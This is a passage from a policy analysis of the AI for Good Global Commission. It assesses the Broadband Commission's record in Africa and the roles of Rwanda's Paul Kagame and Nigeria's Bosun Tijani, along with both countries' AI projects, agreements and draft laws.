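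The commission worked mainly through publications and targets. Over fifteen years it ran more than 35 working groups and issued more than 70 policy recommendations and 15 editions of its yearly report, *The State of Broadband*. Members agreed on four targets in October 2011, and a later set of seven ran until the end of 2025. These voluntary targets described what countries should achieve by a certain date but made no member responsible for meeting them, even though several members ran the networks and set the prices.

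By September 2025 the commission had 48 members, listed in ITU and UNESCO's *The State of Broadband in Africa* (2025). The only African governments among them were Rwanda's and Benin's. Lacina Koné represented the Smart Africa alliance. The mobile operators MTN and Vodacom also had seats, as did Phumzile Mlambo-Ngcuka, a former deputy president of South Africa who runs a foundation. At least three more members were Africans who headed international organisations, including Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus of the World Health Organization. Counting all of these, Africans held at least nine seats, or 19 percent, almost the same share as on the AI commission. African governments have more seats on the AI commission, with four plus the African Union's, compared with two plus Smart Africa's on the Broadband Commission.

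### The seven targets for 2025

The commission published its last full assessment, *The State of Broadband Advocacy Targets* (ITU and UNESCO, 2025), in June 2025. Most of its data were from 2024 or earlier. The table adds estimates of internet use for 2025 from *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (ITU, 2025), and an African price from another ITU report, as reported in *Only 38% of Africa's population used internet in 2024* (Nairametrics, 2025). A dash means the assessment has no separate figure for Africa.

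| Target for 2025 | Result worldwide | Result in Africa |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every country has a funded broadband plan, or counts broadband as a universal service | Missed: 167 countries had a plan or strategy in 2024, down from 170 in 2022 | – |
| 2. Basic broadband costs less than 2% of average monthly income in developing countries | Met for mobile, missed for fixed lines | Missed: basic mobile broadband cost 4.2% in 2024 |
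| 3. Internet use reaches 75% worldwide, 65% in low- and middle-income countries and 35% in the least developed countries | 74% worldwide and 34% in the least developed countries; the middle goal was probably met | 36% in 2025, with no regional goal |
| 4. 60% of young people and adults have basic digital skills | Unknown: about 40 countries at most have data | – |
| 5. 40% of people use digital financial services | Met: 64% of people aged 15 and over made or received digital payments in 2021 | – |
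| 6. The share of small businesses without a connection falls by half from 2018 | Unknown: few countries have data | About 7% of very small firms in seven countries used the internet for business |
| 7. Women and men are equal on all the other targets | Missed: 94 women used the internet for every 100 men, as shares of each group | Missed: women south of the Sahara were 32% less likely than men to use mobile internet in 2023 |

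ITU and UNESCO were a little harsh in concluding that the targets "have not yet been achieved". The commission easily passed its target for digital finance, even allowing for the survey's exclusion of children, and it reached the worldwide goal for mobile prices.

Progress on the middle goal, 65 percent internet use in low- and middle-income countries, also looks better than the assessment suggests. The assessment gives 54 percent for these countries in 2024 and 68 percent for the whole world. The two figures can't both be right, because high-income countries have only about a sixth of the world's people. The lower figure probably covers only lower-middle-income countries. ITU's 2025 estimates imply that internet use outside high-income countries is roughly 70 percent, which is above the goal. ITU (2026) puts worldwide internet use at 76 percent this year, so the worldwide goal was met a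 year late.

Africa did worse on almost every measure. It was the only region to miss the mobile price target. The price there had fallen from 4.6 to 4.2 percent of average income in a year, and at that pace it would take until about 2030 to reach 2 percent. In the least developed countries, a UN category that includes 24 of the 44 states in ITU's Africa region, the gender gap in internet use widened. Women in these countries were 74 percent as likely as men to be online in 2019 and 70 percent as likely in 2024.

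The price target also excluded the cost of a phone. In 2020 the cheapest smartphone cost 62.8 percent of average monthly income in Africa, according to a survey by the Alliance for Affordable Internet that ITU and UNESCO cite. Rwanda nearly met the target in 2024, when a basic package cost 2.1 percent of income, yet most Rwandans couldn't afford internet access. A government could therefore have met the commission's target while most of its people were offline.

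### How many Africans came online

In 2010 ITU estimated that roughly one African in ten used the internet. According to ITU and UNESCO, the share was 25 percent in 2019 and 38 percent in 2024. ITU's figure for 2025 is 36 percent, but the apparent fall is most likely due to ITU revising its earlier estimates every year as new surveys arrive. The safest conclusion is that internet use rose from about a tenth of the population to somewhat over a third while the commission existed.

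"Africa" here means ITU's region, which leaves out Egypt, Morocco and the rest of North Africa. ITU's announcement of its 2026 estimates gives no number for the region, but it puts low-income countries at 32 percent, compared with 23 percent in the previous year's edition. A jump that large in one year is more likely to come from revised estimates or a changed list of countries than from new users.

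Africa gained many internet users but did not catch up with the world average. It was 28 percentage points behind in 2019 and 38 points behind in 2025, though data revisions account for some of the difference.

Coverage is no longer the main obstacle to mobile internet use in Africa. Mobile broadband now reaches 92 percent of Africans, but only 28 percent use mobile internet on their own device, according to GSMA figures in allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026). The GSMA blames the price of devices, a lack of digital skills and a shortage of local content. This matters for the spread of AI by phone, since building more masts will do little for people who already have coverage.

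### Giga and the members' own projects

The best-known project with roots in the commission is Giga, which UNICEF and ITU started in 2019 to connect every school in the world to the internet by 2030. Giga first maps where schools are and whether they have a connection, then helps governments estimate the cost, find money and negotiate with suppliers. It has mapped more than two million schools, but that number is a poor guide to how many it has brought online. A map can show an education ministry which schools are offline, but pupils benefit only once someone pays for a connection and keeps paying for it.

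The commission's part in Giga is also unclear. Munga says it "seeded" the project, while the Broadband Commission more cautiously lists Giga among several initiatives that its work continues to inform. Both of Giga's parent agencies had seats on the commission, so it was at least a natural place to look for support. Giga and ITU's Partner2Connect coalition both continued after the commission ended.

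Some of the African successes in the commission's reports are its members' own programmes. Vodacom reported on its work, including a coding course that more than 16,000 girls have completed and a free training site, built with Microsoft, with over 100,000 registered learners in South Africa. These may be good programmes, but a mobile operator has its own reasons to train future customers and staff, and Vodacom might well have run them without a seat on the commission. The AI commission will also be tempted to count work its members were already doing.

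### Kagame's reading and Munga's

At the July launch, Kagame said the Broadband Commission had "actually delivered results" because connectivity had risen on every continent, including Africa, according to allAfrica's *Success of New Commission On AI Depends On Public, Private Cooperation* (2026). Benioff hoped the AI commission would have a similar impact. But Munga wrote that raising an issue "is not the same as closing a gap", pointing out that the Broadband Commission had missed several of its more ambitious targets and that Africa was furthest from the goal of getting everyone online.

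Kagame and Munga are both right about the figures. Kagame compares 2025 with 2010, a comparison by which almost any internet body would look successful. Munga uses the commission's own targets, which is a stricter test and a fair one, since the commission chose them. Kagame also has an interest in the commission being judged a success, because he co-chaired it throughout.

Neither comparison shows how much of the rise the commission caused, because the networks were spreading anyway. The share of Africans outside the Mediterranean countries who lacked mobile broadband coverage fell from about half in 2014 to a quarter in 2019, according to News Central's *Just 9% of Africans Lack Internet Coverage*. The article puts the latest figure for the whole continent at 9 percent. Companies had strong commercial reasons to build networks. Mobile operators south of the Sahara invested more than $28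 billion in about five years, according to ITU and UNESCO, and private investors provided $4.8 billion of the $7.1 billion committed to Africa's digital infrastructure in 2018.

The timing also suggests that factors other than the commission increased African internet use. SEACOM, an undersea cable along Africa's east coast, entered service in July 2009, ten months before the commission's launch. A second cable, EASSy, followed in July 2010, two months after the launch, so its backers must have planned and paid for it much earlier. Together, the cables significantly cut retail internet prices in Mozambique. A decade later, the pandemic pushed better-off households online for work and school. Anyone judging the commission by a simple chart of African internet use since 2010 would credit it with the effects of the cables and the pandemic.

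A proper test would need a group of similar countries that the commission did not try to influence, but it addressed its advice to every government. It would be difficult to isolate the effect of a broadband plan by comparing countries that adopted one with those that didn't, because a government that takes the trouble to write a plan probably also licenses more operators or spends more on cables.

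The commission's most visible influence is on how people measure the problem. ITU still judges countries by the 2 percent price target, which it now calls "widely recognized", although the target expired last year. Landlocked developing countries and small island states met it as groups for the first time in 2026, while the least developed countries are still at 6.1 percent. A finance minister considering a tax on mobile data and the minister's critics can both look up how far the country is from the target. The target probably did some good in Africa, though nobody can say how many people it brought online.

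### What the AI commission has copied

The AI commission keeps much of the Broadband Commission's design. Kagame again co-chairs with a very rich businessman, the head of ITU is again vice-chair, and the members again have only persuasion and their own resources. Rwanda, Singapore, ITU, UNESCO, the UN Development Programme, Bharti, MTN, Orange and ZTE had seats on the Broadband Commission in 2025 and also have seats on the AI commission.

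Business has a much larger share of the seats on the new commission, and the UN has a smaller one. Companies hold 27 of the 44 seats, compared with 17 of the Broadband Commission's 48 in September 2025, or 18 counting Slim's. UNESCO, which co-founded and vice-chaired the Broadband Commission, is an ordinary member of the new one. The World Health Organization, UNICEF and the Food and Agriculture Organization all sat on the old commission but are not on the new one's founding list. Their absence is odd for a group that wants to use AI in health, education and food security, and it matters most in countries where these agencies do a lot of the work. The new commission also has no counterparts to the old one's two university professors.

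Judging by its published documents, the AI commission also plans to do less between meetings than the Broadband Commission did. It meets once a year, whereas the Broadband Commission had met four times by October 2011, about seventeen months after its launch. The AI commission promises calls to action but has not announced a yearly progress report.

The AI commission does not appear to have set any measurable targets. That is not yet unusual, since the Broadband Commission agreed on its first four only at its fourth meeting, and the AI commission would reach the same age in December 2027. But its job is harder because no statistics on access to AI are as well established as ITU's counts of internet users, which began years before the Broadband Commission existed. Even the Broadband Commission ended with no reliable result for two of its seven targets for 2025, because too few countries collected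 the data. If the African members want a target that they can hold the companies to, they will have to settle who will measure it before they argue about the number.

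## Rwanda and Paul Kagame's co-chairmanship

As co-chair, Kagame is better placed than any other African member to ask the commission for measurable targets. However, the published documents give the co-chairs no special powers. The commission's *Strategic Overview* only names them, and its website describes the commissioners' work without listing separate duties for Kagame and Benioff. Their "initial term" has no published length and could become a long one, as Kagame's time at the Broadband Commission did.

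Kagame's actions in July are a better guide to the role. On 8 July he opened the commission's first session and then chaired the meeting with Benioff and Bogdan-Martin, according to Umunota's *Kagame launches global AI commission* (2026). The person chairing a meeting usually decides who speaks and sums up what the group has agreed. The commission has no published voting rules, so if members disagree about a call to action, the result may depend on how the chair sums up the discussion. But Benioff is also a co-chair, and the ITU secretariat presumably prepares the agenda and drafts the texts. Kagame can probably get a subject discussed, but he can't make Nvidia or Microsoft fund anything.

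### What Kagame said in Geneva

Kagame first addressed the summit on 8 July. He said that by 2050 Africa would have "the largest, fastest-growing workforce in the world", that young Africans were already building AI products, and that investing in them would benefit everyone, allAfrica reported. For AI to serve humanity, he said, "we must get it right in Africa and everywhere else". Africa's workforce is the fastest-growing, but he was wrong about its size, since the UN projects that Asia will have about twice as many people as Africa in 2050. He also urged governments to invest in digital infrastructure, education and AI governance, according to KT Press' *‘I Thought I Needed a Break’*.

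Later that day Kagame and Benioff launched the commission in a public conversation that Bogdan-Martin moderated. Kagame said there that "neither public sector nor private sector alone would deliver" what the world expects, according to allAfrica. His position is sensible for a small country that can't afford to build its own data centres and models on a large scale. It doesn't settle who should decide when the two sectors disagree, for example when a company wants to keep health data that a ministry considers its own.

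The co-chairs also set different standards for the commission. Benioff said at the launch that it was neither a regulator nor a rulemaking body, and added, "This is a conversation." Kagame said the objective "isn't just to have a conversation" but to turn what members agree on into "tangible and practical outcomes", according to his website, paulkagame.rw. The two views are compatible because a group that can't make rules can still organise projects. But Kagame's standard is harder to meet, and the commission did not appear to have published anything that met it by early December 2026.

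None of these reports mentions Kagame asking for a specific sum, number of chips or deadline, though he may have been more specific in the closed meeting. Readers can therefore judge whether he got what he wanted only against his general aims of more investment in young Africans and AI that doesn't widen existing divisions.

Kagame also said he had thought he "needed to take a break" after the Broadband Commission, but he called the new role "a very good task to carry out".

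### The Kigali summit

Rwanda had been bringing African governments together on AI for more than a year before the commission existed. It hosted the first Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali on 3–4 April 2025. *Tech Hub Chronicles* (2025), from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, reports that 49 African countries, the African Union and the Smart Africa alliance adopted the Africa Declaration on AI at the summit.

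Bosun Tijani of Nigeria, Cina Lawson of Togo and Lerato Mataboge of the African Union, who now sit on the commission with Kagame, attended the AI summit in Kigali, according to Tech Labari's *Africa Launches Landmark AI Declaration at Global Summit in Kigali*. So at least four of the commission's five African policymakers, including Kagame, had already met to discuss AI at an event Rwanda hosted. They could agree on a request before the commission's yearly meeting, which would be hard for a minister without such contacts.

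In his opening speech, Kagame regretted that geopolitical competition was overshadowing the rise of AI and said that Africa "cannot afford to be left behind", according to WardheerNews' *First Africa AI Summit kicks off in Rwanda*. KT Press reported that he made a similar appeal in Geneva, asking governments and companies not to treat AI as another arena for rivalry. This position is in the interest of Rwanda, a small country that buys technology from several powers and would lose if it had to choose between them.

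### The AI Scaling Hub

Rwanda also used the Kigali summit to launch the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, a programme to bring AI applications into public services. The Gates Foundation, which funds the hub, first promised $7.5 million over three years. By October 2025 the total had reached $17.5 million, according to The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda’s AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025). That is a little over a dollar for each Rwandan, enough for trials and some software but not for a national computing centre.

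The hub has five main projects:

- A telemedicine service, built by the Rwandan company Irembo, will assess symptoms and give health advice in Kinyarwanda.
- A forecasting system will help the state medical supplier predict demand and compare prices, so that clinics run out of medicines less often.
- Nurses and midwives with little training will use AI-assisted ultrasound to estimate the age of a pregnancy and spot high-risk cases in under ten minutes.
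- Small farmers will get advice on crops, pests, soil and markets.
- Primary school teachers will photograph answer sheets in English and mathematics for automatic marking.

The designs account for how few Rwandans can afford internet access. Patients will be able to reach the telemedicine service by voice call, text message or the simple menus that work on basic phones, and farmers will also be able to use text messages and recorded voice menus. These options may be more relevant to other African countries than a chatbot that needs a smartphone.

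Neither the government nor the foundation seems to have published results from the projects so far. Yves Iradukunda, a minister of state, told senators in October 2025 that the first applications should be running in 2026. The case for automatic marking rests partly on similar systems in India, which completed 6.23 million assessments in a year. That figure shows that the method can handle large numbers, but not whether pupils learned more.

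### The National AI Agency

On 8 June 2026, about three weeks before the commission's launch, Rwanda's Cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency. Paula Ingabire, the minister responsible for technology, said several institutions were doing AI work but none had "a single mandate to drive AI transformation at national scale", according to The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency*. She named five problems for the agency to solve: slow implementation, a shortage of data ready for AI use, too little computing power, difficulty attracting talent, and a lack of investment.

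iAfrica reported that the agency takes over the work of the ministry's AI Office. The agency will work alongside Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which hosts the Scaling Hub and deals mainly with policy and regulatory experiments. The agency's tasks are more operational and include skills training, research, support for companies and the use of AI across government. The government does not appear to have published the agency's budget, so it is difficult to judge how much of this the agency can do.

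Kagame appointed three senior officials to the agency on 27 October, according to allAfrica. Olivier Twagirayezu, the new chief operations officer, had directed the Scaling Hub since 2025 and previously spent five years at Smart Africa. Jessica Ingabire became chief delivery officer, and Robert Kayinamura became chief strategy and partnerships officer. Twagirayezu's appointment should help the agency continue the hub's projects.

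Rwandan commentators have welcomed the agency but want to see what it does, as in the *New Times* editorial that allAfrica republished as *Rwanda's AI Agency Is Timely, but Delivery Will Matter Most* (2026). allAfrica reported that in August young software developers and start-ups asked for better infrastructure and more opportunities for private firms. They included Samuel Mizero, 26, whose company UMVA AI gives young programmers access to AI coding tools. It would be natural for Kagame to ask Amazon or Nvidia for cheap computing power on their behalf, and the new agency could distribute it.

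The agency is also supposed to attract AI companies and speed up the use of their products while overseeing ethics and safety. An official who has spent a year bringing in a supplier may be reluctant to criticize its product. Many small countries can't easily afford two separate bodies, but Rwanda would have a stronger case as a model for others if someone outside the agency checked the systems it promotes.

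### Agreements with companies on the commission

Anthropic, the American AI company whose co-founder Jack Clark sits on the commission, signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Rwanda more than four months before the launch. Anthropic (2026) announced the memorandum on 17 February and called it the company's first multi-sector government agreement in Africa. The memorandum added health and government software to an education partnership that Anthropic and ALX, an African training provider, had announced in November 2025.

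Under the agreement, Anthropic gives government developers access to its Claude models, with training and credits to build on them. The company will also support the health ministry's plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its work on malaria and maternal deaths. According to Anthropic, the education part includes 2,000 paid Claude licences for teachers, AI training for public servants, and a Claude-based learning assistant in eight African countries.

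The Rwandan Ministry of ICT and Innovation's announcement, *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, describes the same three areas and emphasises "strong country ownership". Neither announcement specifies the price, what happens to the data, or who pays for the tools after three years. Other governments would most want advice on these terms. Kagame could help the commission's other African members by sharing the text of the agreement with them, if Anthropic agreed.

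The table puts Rwanda's main AI projects and agreements in order. All of them came before the commission's launch on 2 July 2026.

| Date | Project or agreement | Published funding | Outside partner on the commission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI Scaling Hub, with the Gates Foundation | $7.5 million, later $17.5 million | No |
| November 2025 | Education partnership with Anthropic and ALX | None | Anthropic |
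| January 2026 | AI in clinics, with the Gates Foundation and OpenAI | $50 million over two years, for several African countries | No |
| February 2026 | Three-year agreement with Anthropic | None | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | National AI Agency approved | None | No outside partner named |

The clinic project suggests that Rwanda doesn't need the commission to attract a leading AI company. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI plan to support 1,000 clinics across Africa, starting with more than 50 in Rwanda, according to Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics* (2026). Neither organization is a founding member of the commission. Rwanda has one health worker for every 1,000 patients, a quarter of the recommended number, so the project meets an obvious need.

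Other members' business in Rwanda is older than Anthropic's. MTN and Bharti's Airtel both run mobile networks there, and other companies on the commission may have agreements of their own. The Anthropic agreement predates Kagame's seat on the commission, so the seat cannot have helped him win it. Rwanda's openness to AI companies and Kagame's years on the Broadband Commission probably made him an attractive choice as co-chair. Those years may also have helped him meet executives, which could have contributed indirectly to the agreement.

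The co-chairmanship mostly adds visibility and regular contact to relationships Rwanda already had. A new agreement between a member company and an African government that had none before would be much better evidence that a seat on the commission brings influence.

### Whether Kagame can speak for Africa

Kagame has led more international bodies than most heads of state. He chaired the African Union in 2018–19, the East African Community from 2018 to 2021 and the Commonwealth from 2022 to 2024, according to the AI for Good Global Commission's *Co-Chair — H.E. President Paul Kagame*. He also chairs the board of Smart Africa, which includes 42 African heads of state, the African Union's infrastructure commissioner and the head of ITU, allAfrica reported. The last two, Mataboge and Bogdan-Martin, also serve with him on the Commission.

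Kagame's best claim to speak for Africa is his Smart Africa post, because the alliance includes more than three-quarters of the continent's countries. He can also draw on Rwanda's experience. In April 2023 it became the first African country to adopt a comprehensive AI policy, according to iAfrica, and its mobile data is cheap by African standards. In Tech Policy Press, Munga counted Kagame's co-chairmanship among the features that distinguish the commission from other AI bodies.

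Although Kagame chairs Smart Africa, nothing in the commission's published documents suggests that the alliance or the African Union nominated him, and he does not have to report back to either. He has no mandate to represent Latin America or the Pacific. Rwanda has about 14 million people, around 1% of Africa's population. It is small, densely populated and centrally run, so a ministry can introduce a system nationwide far more easily than in Nigeria or the Democratic Republic of Congo. Rwanda's relations with Congo are also hostile. UN experts have reported that Rwandan troops fought alongside the M23 rebels there, while Rwanda denies backing the group.

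The most serious objection to Kagame's co-chairmanship is his government's treatment of its critics. Freedom House, an American organisation that grades political rights, rates Rwanda "Not Free", and the country's electoral commission declared Kagame the winner of the 2024 presidential election with 99 percent of the vote. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that Rwandan authorities and their proxies had used killings, kidnappings and threats against Rwandans abroad. Government spokesperson Yolande Makolo replied that Human Rights Watch was presenting a distorted picture and ignoring the country's progress since the genocide.

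The allegations of digital surveillance against Rwanda are closer to the commission's subject. In July 2021 Amnesty International and the journalism group Forbidden Stories reported that Rwandan authorities had potentially targeted more than 3,500 activists, journalists and politicians with Pegasus, spyware that can read everything on a phone. Amnesty's technicians found traces of it on the phone of Carine Kanimba, whose father, the government critic Paul Rusesabagina, was then on trial in Kigali. Vincent Biruta, the foreign minister at the time, said Rwanda did not use the software and lacked the technical ability to do so.

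Axios, KT Press and *The New Times*, whose report allAfrica republished, don't mention these criticisms in their coverage of Kagame's appointment. KT Press and *The New Times* are Rwandan outlets that generally support the government, so they were unlikely to include them.

The objection has less force when the commission discusses access, because a president with a poor record on civil liberties can still bargain well for cheaper computing power, and Rwandan patients may benefit. It matters much more for the commission's work on trust, which should cover what governments may do with AI as well as what companies may do. AI makes it easier to search intercepted messages and camera footage, and a journalist in Kigali may want limits on this that the government would oppose. Kagame can't credibly represent both the government and the journalist, and the founding list includes no human rights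 organisation to argue for the journalist's side.

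## Nigeria and Bosun Tijani's seat

Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's minister of communications, innovation and digital economy, is the only commissioner who represents the Nigerian government. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala is also Nigerian, but she sits on the commission as head of the World Trade Organization. Before entering politics, Tijani co-founded and ran Co-Creation Hub (CcHUB), a technology and innovation centre with a presence in Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda and Namibia, according to the AI for Good Global Commission's *H.E. Dr ‘Bosun Tijani*. He was still minister in mid-November 2026, when he led Nigeria's delegation to ITU's conference in Doha, as Ajayi (2026) reported in *Nigeria retains seat on ITU Council for 2027–2030*.

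### What Nigeria offered and asked for

Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy announced Tijani's appointment in *Honourable Minister, Dr. ‘Bosun Tijani Joins AI for Good Global Commission*. The ministry presented the appointment as a sign of "Nigeria's growing leadership" in international discussions of AI. It said he would contribute the country's experience in making AI policy, training people and supporting technology companies.

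Tijani's own request was very general. He said that the benefits of AI must be "accessible to all countries and all people", and that Nigeria wanted AI to create opportunities for its young people. He didn't name a sum of money, an amount of computing power or a company he wanted help from.

In a November speech to the Oxford Global Think Tank, Tijani listed five foundations for a country that wants to benefit from AI: connectivity; computing and data infrastructure; data; skills and research; and policy and institutions. Government could invest in these, he said, but "it is businesses that will build the growth" (Jeremiah, 2026, *FG laying solid AI foundation for businesses to thrive*). If Nigeria most needs private investment, the commission is a sensible place to look for it, since most of its members come from business.

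### Chair of the ITU Council

Tijani's most powerful international post is probably chair of ITU's governing Council, rather than his seat on the commission. The Council elected him vice-chair in June 2025, which gave Nigeria its first leadership position there in nearly five decades, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Communication minister, Tijani, elected ITU Council vice chair*. He became chair on 28 April 2026.

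The Council meets once a year, as the commission does, but it has much more power. According to ITU, the Council approves the agency's budgets, coordinates its work programmes and controls its spending. If the Council refuses to pay for an activity, the secretariat has to find the money elsewhere or stop the activity.

The chair guides a discussion among 48 governments and can't make these decisions alone. On taking the post, Tijani promised "fairness, balance" and respect for every member state's sovereignty, according to the ministry's *Honourable Minister, Dr. ’Bosun Tijani Appointed Chair of ITU Council 2026* (2026). He would find it hard to use the chair openly for Nigerian projects. But the post lets him see ITU's plans early, because the past, current and future chairs prepare the sessions together.

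The two roles also overlap awkwardly. Tijani chaired the Council session in April and May that set aside money for short-term AI for Good staff. If the commission relies on those staff, he presided over a decision that helped fund a body he joined about two months later. The secretariat that invited him also answers to the Council. He was a natural choice as an AI minister from Africa's most populous country, but his Council post probably also helped him get the seat.

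Nigeria could use this overlap. The 13 African states on the Council, including Nigeria, could ask the secretariat what the commission costs and whether its member companies contribute. The published documents give commissioners no formal right to demand this information. Tijani's year as chair is ending, but Nigeria won re-election to the Council in November and will keep its vote until 2030.

Nigeria may not keep its place on the commission if Tijani leaves office. ITU has not published a rule on whether the next minister would inherit the seat, and Nigeria holds a presidential election in early 2027.

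### Nigeria's AI bills

In the allAfrica opinion piece *Ambition Without Architecture* (2026), Godwin Agaba Ochube pointed out that Nigeria has a data protection act from 2023 but no binding law specifically for AI. Ochube argued that the act governs what happens to data, not what AI systems do with it, so it largely doesn't cover automated bias. A bank could handle a customer's data properly and still use a biased model to refuse a loan.

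Munga cites Nigeria as an early case of an African government moving from AI strategies to law. The move is incomplete, and reports about it often mix bills with policy papers. The table separates the two, using policy analyst Victoria Adaramola's overview in *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* and later reports on the main bill.

| Document | Type | What it contains | Latest known stage |
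|---|---|---|---|
| National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill | Bill | Rules for digital transactions and government services, with a chapter on AI | Third reading, July 2026 |
| Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill | Bill | Payments and local data storage by foreign technology companies | Introduced in 2025 |
| National Artificial Intelligence Commission (Establishment) Bill | Bill | A new national commission to oversee AI | Introduced in 2025 |
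| National AI Strategy | Policy paper | Proposals for AI principles, a regulator and risk management | Published in 2024 |

The first of these has come closest to becoming law. The 2025 text on the website of Nigeria's National Assembly would require anyone who develops, deploys or uses an AI system to make sure it is fair, safe, explainable and under human oversight. A named person or organisation would have to answer for what the system does, and people would need a way to contest its decisions. In the loan example, the customer could ask how the bank reached its decision and challenge it.

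The bill places more detailed duties on "artificial intelligence agents", its term for the people and companies responsible for AI systems, not software. They would have to keep records that an outside auditor can check, look for discriminatory results and tell users about a system's limits. These duties depend on the level of risk and on what the company can afford, so a start-up in Lagos would have less to do than Google.

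The National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) would enforce the rules. It could inspect companies, order audits and suspend the use of AI systems that pose serious risks. It could also make a company compensate people it had harmed or hand over the profits from a violation. The maximum fine would be ₦10 million (about $7,300) or 2 percent of the company's yearly revenue from Nigeria, whichever is higher. Two percent is the higher amount once a company earns more than ₦500 million (roughly $370,000) a year in the country, so large AI companies could be fined more than ₦10 million. But a company that offers a free chatbot to millions of Nigerians may earn little there, and the threat of suspension would matter more to it than the fine.

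NITDA would not be fully independent, because it would need the minister's approval to sort AI systems into the risk levels that determine how strict the rules are for each system. The minister would also publish the yearly report on AI systems' compliance and effects. Tijani or a successor would therefore be courting AI companies while helping to decide how strictly NITDA regulates them. Rwanda's new AI agency has a similar conflict.

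### Repeated delays

The main bill reached the Senate in July 2024. On 10 November 2025 the National Assembly Library Trust Fund reported, in *Digital Economy Bill Poised for Presidential Assent*, that it was due to go to President Bola Tinubu that week. allAfrica's *Tinubu Will Sign Landmark Digital Bill Into Law This Month* reported that Tijani expected Tinubu to sign it the same month. One government office had objected that the bill overlapped with the powers of the bodies that run the civil service and public procurement. In January 2026 WeeTracker's *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* gave March as the expected date.

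In July Shuaib Salisu, the senator sponsoring the bill, told an AI conference in Lagos that it was in its third reading and would become law "in the next few weeks", according to ThisDay's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). He attributed the latest amendments to the UN's new convention on cybercrime. The bill's passage had apparently not been reported by early December. If it does not pass before the current parliament's term ends in June 2027, it would normally have to start again.

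The final law may also differ from the 2025 text. Salisu said the bill sorts AI systems into "about four or five" categories with different requirements, whereas the 2025 text left the categories to NITDA.

### The bill aimed at foreign companies

The Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill would affect technology companies on the commission more directly. Foreign companies that train AI models on Nigerian data would have to pay 2 percent of their annual Nigerian revenue into a national AI development fund. AI companies would have to do at least 30 percent of their research and development that uses Nigerian data in Nigeria. Foreign digital companies would also have to store Nigerian users' data in the country and get NITDA's approval before sending any of it abroad.

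These demands are far more concrete than anything Tijani has publicly asked of the commission, and they would bring in money without relying on companies' goodwill. But a company that earns little in Nigeria might withdraw a service rather than pay for a local data centre, and smaller Nigerian firms that rely on foreign cloud services could lose the most. Adaramola also warns that the bill could conflict with the data protection act, which allows some transfers abroad without prior approval. The bill is still a proposal, but even the prospect of it might help Tijani bargain for voluntary investment.

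### The National AI Trust

In June 2026, a few weeks before the commission's launch, Tijani presented plans for a National AI Trust at a two-day meeting in London. The Trust would guide AI adoption, investment and responsible innovation in Nigeria. Tijani wants it to be separate from the government so it can outlast the current administration, according to Warwick Business School, which hosted the meeting. He called the plan the first of its kind in the world.

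It is too early to judge that claim, because in June the participants were still discussing how to structure, fund and govern the Trust and whom it should answer to. The London meeting was one of three on the Trust's design, and the only one outside Nigeria. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, and CcHUB helped to organise it, but the organisers did not name anyone who would pay for the Trust. They promised a report that would help to set the Trust up formally.

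CcHUB is also the plan's research and design lead, according to Warwick Business School. It has relevant experience across several African countries, but Tijani co-founded it and used to run it. This is an uncomfortable start for a body that is supposed to be independent of the government. The organisers could address the concern by publishing how they chose CcHUB and by letting people with no connection to the minister appoint the Trust's leaders.

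The Trust's relationship to NITDA is also unclear. NITDA would have legal powers if the main bill passed, while the Trust, much like the commission, seems likely to have only its reputation and the ability to give advice. Advice from outside government could still be useful if the Trust were free to criticise both NITDA and the minister.

Tijani told the London audience that Africa needed representation in AI and that "we need participation beyond the US and the West". The Guardian Nigeria's *Bosun Tijani launches Nigeria’s AI trust vision in London* also reported the speech. Microsoft and UNESCO, which both now have seats on the commission, took part in the meeting, so Nigeria could evidently bring them into a discussion of its AI plans before the commission existed.

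### The language model and the training programme

Nigeria's clearest AI result so far is a government-backed large language model, the type of system behind chatbots. Tijani said in November that it could communicate in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo, Ibibio and accented English. Covering four of Nigeria's several hundred languages is a modest start, though they include the three largest, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo.

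The case for public money is strongest for Ibibio, which has far fewer speakers than the other three languages. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers, so Google and OpenAI have a commercial reason to improve their models' Hausa, but they have much less reason to work on Ibibio. Tijani gave no test scores or user numbers in the speech, so it is hard to tell whether a Yoruba speaker would get better answers from the Nigerian model than from a commercial one.

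The government's training programme, 3 Million Technical Talent, is named for its target, which equals a little over 1 percent of the population. Tijani again said the government was still pursuing it. Tech Economy reported that he has called his seat on the board of UNITAR, the UN's training institute, a validation of the programme. The number of trainees who finished a course and then found technical work would be much better evidence that the programme works.

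The planned fibre-optic network is the largest of these projects. Tijani said Nigeria was investing $2 billion in 90,000 kilometres of cable, which any operator could pay to use. Reports from June disagree on whether the money had been raised. A speaker at the London meeting said Tijani had secured more than $2 billion, while The Guardian Nigeria wrote that the ministry was still trying to raise it. Until the money is secured, the 90,000 kilometres are also best read as a target.

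### What the commission could add

Nigeria can pass its own laws, train its own people and build a language model without the commission, but it has more difficulty getting advanced computing power cheaply. The government plans shared computing capacity for researchers, which the chip and cloud companies on the commission could supply at a discount. A formal offer through the commission might also be open to Togo and Namibia, which have much less bargaining power.

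Undersea cables may be an even better subject for Tijani to raise. Most advanced AI systems run in data centres abroad, so a hospital in Lagos could lose access to one it relies on when a cable breaks, even if the fibre network on land is good. No country can solve this alone, because the cables cross many jurisdictions. Tijani already co-chairs an ITU advisory body on cable resilience. Google, MTN, Orange and Vodafone have all invested in cables around Africa and have seats on the commission. The companies could agree to share repair ships or spare capacity without waiting for a treaty.

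Such requests would be more influential if African governments made them together. Later in July, Tijani called for deeper cooperation among member states at an African Telecommunications Union conference in Abuja, according to YNaija's *Dr. Tijani Calls for Deeper Cooperation Among Member States* (2026). The union could be a useful place to agree on a common list of requests before the commission meets again.

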